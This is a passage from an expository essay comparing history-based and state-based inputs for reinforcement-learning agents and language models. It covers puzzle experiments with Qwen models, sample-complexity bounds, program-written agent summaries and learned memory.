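The second network had complete information about its position, because the list of actions determines it. But there are 1,023 possible lists of up to nine actions and only ten positions. When the first network returns to position 3 after a mistake, it can use what it learned there before, while the second network receives a longer list that it may never have seen. The standard theorem guarantees that each network has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on its current input, so it can't explain why only one of them succeeded.

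### Three puzzles

Yuan and Xie then trained language models on Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto target squares) and Futoshiki (filling a grid with digits that must satisfy inequalities). The history-based model received the starting board and a list of its moves, while the state-based model received the current board. A third version received all the boards and moves so far. They trained each model first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. The models had to output each move without writing out any reasoning first.

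The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the puzzle, with 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles:

| Model | Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | History | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Boards and history | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | History | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Boards and history | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
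| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

The paper's more detailed results give slightly different figures for Qwen3-4B with the history alone (93.5, 2.3 and 0.1), which doesn't affect the comparison.

The state-based models also did better on puzzles harder than any in training. With ten blanks in each Sudoku instead of six, Qwen3-4B solved 77.8 per cent from the current board and 69.2 per cent from the history. From the current board, it solved 31.6 per cent of the harder Sokoban puzzles and 42.6 per cent of the harder Futoshiki puzzles, but it solved none of either from the history.

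After the worked examples, the history-based Qwen3-4B solved 22 per cent of the Sokoban puzzles at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning then reduced this share to 4 per cent, whereas it raised the state-based version's share from 28 to 81 per cent.

### How much of the gain comes from tracking the board

During training, the environment applied each of the state-based model's moves and supplied the resulting board. At test time, a separate model trained on between 91,000 and 174,000 examples per puzzle predicted the board. The history-based model had no such help and had to work out the current board from the list of moves while choosing its next one.

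The version that received both the boards and the history didn't have to track the board but still had redundant text, so its results show roughly how much of the gain came from adding the boards and how much from removing the history. For Qwen3-4B, adding the boards produced about three quarters of the total improvement on Sokoban and three fifths on Futoshiki. Removing the history then added 19 percentage points on Sokoban and 31 on Futoshiki. On Sudoku, only removing the history helped.

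Yuan and Xie also trained models on worked examples alone, using more of them than before. Qwen3-4B then solved 57.9 per cent of Futoshiki attempts from the history and 62.5 per cent from the current board. The network could therefore play reasonably well from the history, even though reinforcement learning had failed to produce that ability. On Sokoban, it solved only 2.2 per cent from the history and 56.2 per cent from the current board, so the history-based model may have been unable to track the board in a single step.

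In a further test, Yuan and Xie skipped the worked examples and replaced the final reward with the exact advantage of every move, so the learner no longer had to discover which of its moves had caused a success. The gap on Futoshiki shrank from about 75 points to 10. They attribute the remaining gap to generalisation, because a history-based model has to learn separately that different sequences of moves lead to the same board.

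Preparing a model with more worked examples can also reduce the harm from redundant text. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started Sudoku training after 43 per cent of the worked examples, the version given both the boards and the history learned more slowly than the state-based version and ended slightly lower. It caught up as the number of examples increased.

Yuan and Xie deliberately excluded from the experiment a history-based model that reasons before it moves, because models that reason tend to predict future boards themselves. Such a model might need much less help. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file task, reasoning made a model much better at inferring the current locks from past events.

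### What the sample-complexity theorem shows

Yuan and Xie also derive bounds on how far the best policy found during training can fall short of the optimum. They assume a deterministic environment, H steps per run and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For a history-based learner, the shortfall is at most

H ε_opt + H √C ε_stat.

Here ε_opt is the error left by the optimisation method, and ε_stat is the typical error in the learner's estimates of the advantages. C is large when the policies used in training rarely do what an optimal policy does. At a given step, the optimal policy produces a given history and action with probability d\*, and the training policy produces them with probability d. C is the average of (d\*/d)² over the training policy's own runs, at the step and round of training where that average is largest.

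For a state-based learner, the formula uses probabilities of states and actions instead of histories and actions. It has an extra term, 2H³ε_P, where ε_P is the largest probability that the predicted next state is wrong.

Suppose a training policy fills ten Sudoku blanks correctly but in random order, and we compare it with an optimal policy that uses one fixed order. There are 10! possible orders, so C is about 3.6 million when the state is the whole history. C drops to 1,260 when the state is just the board, which shows which blanks are filled but not the order in which they were filled. The factor √C falls from about 1,905 to about 35.

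Yuan and Xie's formula gives no such saving for the combination lock, the example they use to illustrate it. An agent can be at position h on step h only if all its earlier actions were correct, so only one history leads there at that step. If the training policy chooses each action by a fair coin toss, C is 1,024 for both histories and positions. The position-based network must have succeeded for another reason, such as being able to reuse what it learned whenever it returned to a position.

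Both results are upper bounds, so a larger bound for histories doesn't prove that a history-based learner must be slow. The comparison also assumes that both learners estimate advantages equally well. Even rare errors in the predicted state can make the extra term large. With H = 10 and one wrong prediction in a thousand, the term is 2, while the highest possible return is 10.

### Summaries written as programs

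A smaller state can also help an agent that has finished training. Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as a fixed agent and changed only its input text. At each step, a short Python program combined the previous summary, the last action and the new observation into a new summary. The agent chose its next action from the task description and this summary, without the original history.

A genetic algorithm searched for the programs, using a language model to propose changes to existing programs and repair those that failed. A program counted as adequate if the agent using it kept at least 90 per cent of the success it had with the full history and read fewer tokens than with the starting program.

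The tests used six kinds of household task in ALFWorld and four kinds of science task in ScienceWorld. The summaries cut the agent's average input by up to 71 per cent on ALFWorld and 57 per cent on ScienceWorld. Over three runs of 254 new tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time with the summaries and 80.2 per cent with the full history. The difference of +1.7 points has a 95 per cent interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so the summaries could still slightly lower the success rate.

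For the task of finding an object and putting it somewhere, the program kept the agent's location, the object it held, the places it had searched and its stage in the task. This reduced the average input from 281 tokens to 82. But for tasks with two objects, and for the science tasks on forces, the search found nothing better than a list of the last 40 steps. The forces tasks lasted at most 40 steps, so that list contained the whole history. Results for a single kind of task can be noisy: the agent with the ordinary full history scored 42, 92 and 58 per cent in three runs of the forces tasks.

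The summary's content matters as well as its length. A window of recent steps with about the same number of tokens scored 10.0 points lower than the programs (interval 5.9 to 13.9). Chittepu and colleagues also hid parts of the summaries from the agent. In the cleaning task, hiding the record of which objects were clean reduced success from 73 to 4 per cent, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

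The input shrinks by a larger proportion on longer tasks. In BabyAI, where an agent searches a set of rooms for up to 576 steps, a program that tracked the agent's position and heading cut the average input by 95 per cent. The summaries for ALFWorld also worked with another model, Qwen-3.5-397B, whose success changed by −1.5 points (−5.9 to +2.5). Chittepu and colleagues warn that summaries won't always transfer between agents, since a summary that suits one may leave out something another uses.

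As with the puzzles, the program does some of the agent's work. It reads past events and reports that an object is clean, so the agent doesn't have to infer this from the text. The effect of shortening the input is therefore hard to separate from the effect of preparing it better. The same problem affects *FactAgent*, a search agent from *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation*, which replaces its raw history with a store of extracted facts. FactAgent beat the strongest competing method by 3.2 points on average, but its training also rewarded useful intermediate steps.

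### Preserving success without preserving behaviour

Chittepu and colleagues could have required the agent to act the same way with the summary as with the full history. They measure the difference in behaviour by

B = Σ E[ TV(π_full(· | h), π(· | σ(h))) ].

The sum runs over the steps of a task, and TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities. The average is over the histories the agent reaches when it uses the summary.

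The probability of success can fall by at most B. After any history and action, the probability of eventual success lies between 0 and 1, so changing the action probabilities at one step by a distance x changes the chance of success by at most x. Adding these changes over all steps gives the bound.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a summary can change behaviour without reducing reward. Suppose the two prizes are equally good and the full-history agent takes A after the front door and the other prize after the side door. An agent that sees only "in the room" must take A with the same probability p after both. Its behaviour differs from the full-history agent's by B = 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, which is at least 0.4. A rule that required B to be below 0.1 would reject this summary, even though using it loses no reward.

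Chittepu and colleagues therefore require only that success not fall by much. This allows smaller summaries and summaries that improve the agent's performance. Their reason is that many tasks have several successful courses of action. They thereby concede that the original agent may respond to details of its history that its success doesn't depend on. If the agent still succeeds after a program deletes those details, it didn't need them, but it may have been using them.

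The requirement is also relative to one agent. The standard theorem and the theorem on sufficient summaries are about the best achievable return, but these summaries preserve that agent's success rate of about 80 per cent. A stronger agent might solve some of the remaining tasks using information that the programs discard.

### Learning the summary and the policy together

An agent can also learn what to remember while it learns how to act. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) study environments in which the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history. The agent has a memory m with finitely many values. One learned rule, ν, updates the memory from its previous value, the last action and the new observation, and another, π, chooses an action from the memory alone.

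Their main theorem gives the gradient of the expected return J with respect to the weights of both rules:

∇J = E[ Σ Rₜ ( ∇ log ν(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) + ∇ log π(aₜ | mₜ) ) ]

Here Rₜ is the total reward from step t onwards. The environment's probabilities affect the average but don't depend on the weights, so the gradient contains no derivatives of them. The method in effect treats writing to memory as a second kind of action. If high rewards tend to follow a certain memory update, training makes that update more likely.

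Requiring a policy to depend only on the memory rules out no policies if the memory has a separate value for every history, just as when histories are treated as states. The requirement therefore matters only when the memory is small.

Kar and colleagues tested the method on five small tasks, including a maze whose 11 locations produce only 7 different observations. In all five, it did better than two versions of an older method that learns a summary by predicting rewards and observations. This supports the point, made earlier with the matching bonus, that an agent can sometimes act well with less than a sufficient summary. They didn't compare the method with an agent that uses its full history.

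The convergence theorem is weaker than the experimental results might suggest, because it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small on average, which can also happen at a poor policy. Suppose the two doors are equally likely and the reward is 1 when the prize matches the door. If the agent sets its memory at random and then picks a prize at random, it earns 0.5 on average. Recording the door wouldn't help while the choice of prize ignores the memory, and using the memory wouldn't help while it contains nothing about the door. The gradient is therefore zero, although a better policy earns 1. With random starting weights, training is unlikely to begin exactly at this policy, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee that the agent learns a good memory.

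### When history helps even though the state is visible

The puzzle experiments suggest that redundant history makes learning harder, but history may sometimes help. *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes* (Patil, Mahajan and Precup, 2024) studies agents that can observe the whole state but compress it into a limited set of features before acting. Two states with the same features look identical to the policy, and the past can help tell them apart.

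The example has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and a feature with only two values. State 3 carries a large penalty. Each action leads to one of two next states with equal probability, so an agent that knows the previous state and its own last action needs one more bit to identify the current state. If the feature supplies that bit and the agent knows the starting state, it can track the state exactly and follow the optimal policy.

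Patil and colleagues claim that, without history, no feature with two values can keep the agent out of state 3. The transitions they list support only a weaker claim. If a feature gives states 0 and 1 one value and states 2 and 3 the other, an agent that starts outside state 3 can avoid it forever. But states 0, 2 and 3 each require a different action, so a memoryless policy that sees only two values can't act optimally in all of them. If such a policy avoids state 3 from every other state, an agent that starts in state 3 stays there with probability one half at each step, whereas under the optimal policy it leaves at once. The loss grows without bound as the penalty increases.

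Their bound on the loss for learned features adds a term to the earlier one for approximate summaries, 2ε/(1 − γ), which assumed exact transition probabilities. If the features predict the next state's probabilities only to within δ, measured by the sum of absolute differences, and the predicted rewards span a range R, the extra term is

γδR/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this term is 0.9, compared with 0.2 for a reward error of 0.01. Errors about the next state can therefore matter much more than errors of the same size about the reward.

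Patil and colleagues replaced ordinary layers of a PPO agent with a recurrent network that summarised the past, and tested the agent on six simulated robot tasks, with 50 runs each. It learned faster and performed better than the memoryless agents. The recurrent network was also trained to predict rewards and next states, so memory alone may not explain its advantage over ordinary PPO. But one of the memoryless agents made similar predictions, and it also did worse than the recurrent agent.

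These results are consistent with the standard theorem, which allows a positional policy to be any function of the state. A network that loses part of the state may not be able to represent the optimal policy. In the puzzles, by contrast, the current board was short enough for the model to read in full, and an optimal player didn't need the list of earlier moves.

### The policy an unaided agent learns

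A comparison of success rates doesn't tell us how an agent with its full history uses it. Yuan and Xie ran one test that comes closer. They took the Qwen3-4B models trained on both boards and history, then removed parts of the input without retraining:

| Input at test time | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boards and moves | 89.1 | 58.2 | 44.2 |
| Current board only | 39.2 | 3.1 | 26.6 |
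| Everything except the current board | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the models rely mainly on the current board. That is plausible for Sudoku and Futoshiki, but the Sokoban model did almost as badly with only the current board as without it. A policy that depended on the board alone would have scored the same in the first two rows, so none of these models had learned one, even though the board contained everything relevant and an optimal policy of this kind existed. Ties can't explain the difference, because removing the history lowered success.

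The most likely explanation is that the shortened inputs were unfamiliar. In training, these models saw a board without a history only before the first move, so they never saw a half-finished board without one. The test doesn't show how the models would respond to two ordinary histories that lead to the same board.

Sudoku would suit the experiment proposed earlier, because filling the same two blanks in either order leaves identical boards, and filling any remaining blank is an equally good next move. A model could work down the grid if it started at the top and up the grid if it started at the bottom, and still solve every puzzle, so a success rate of 92 per cent doesn't rule out such a habit.

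The earlier calculation with a reference policy suggests that if this habit came from pretraining or the worked examples, reinforcement learning would not push the model to drop it. But if the model sees only the current board, both orders produce the same input, so the habit is impossible.
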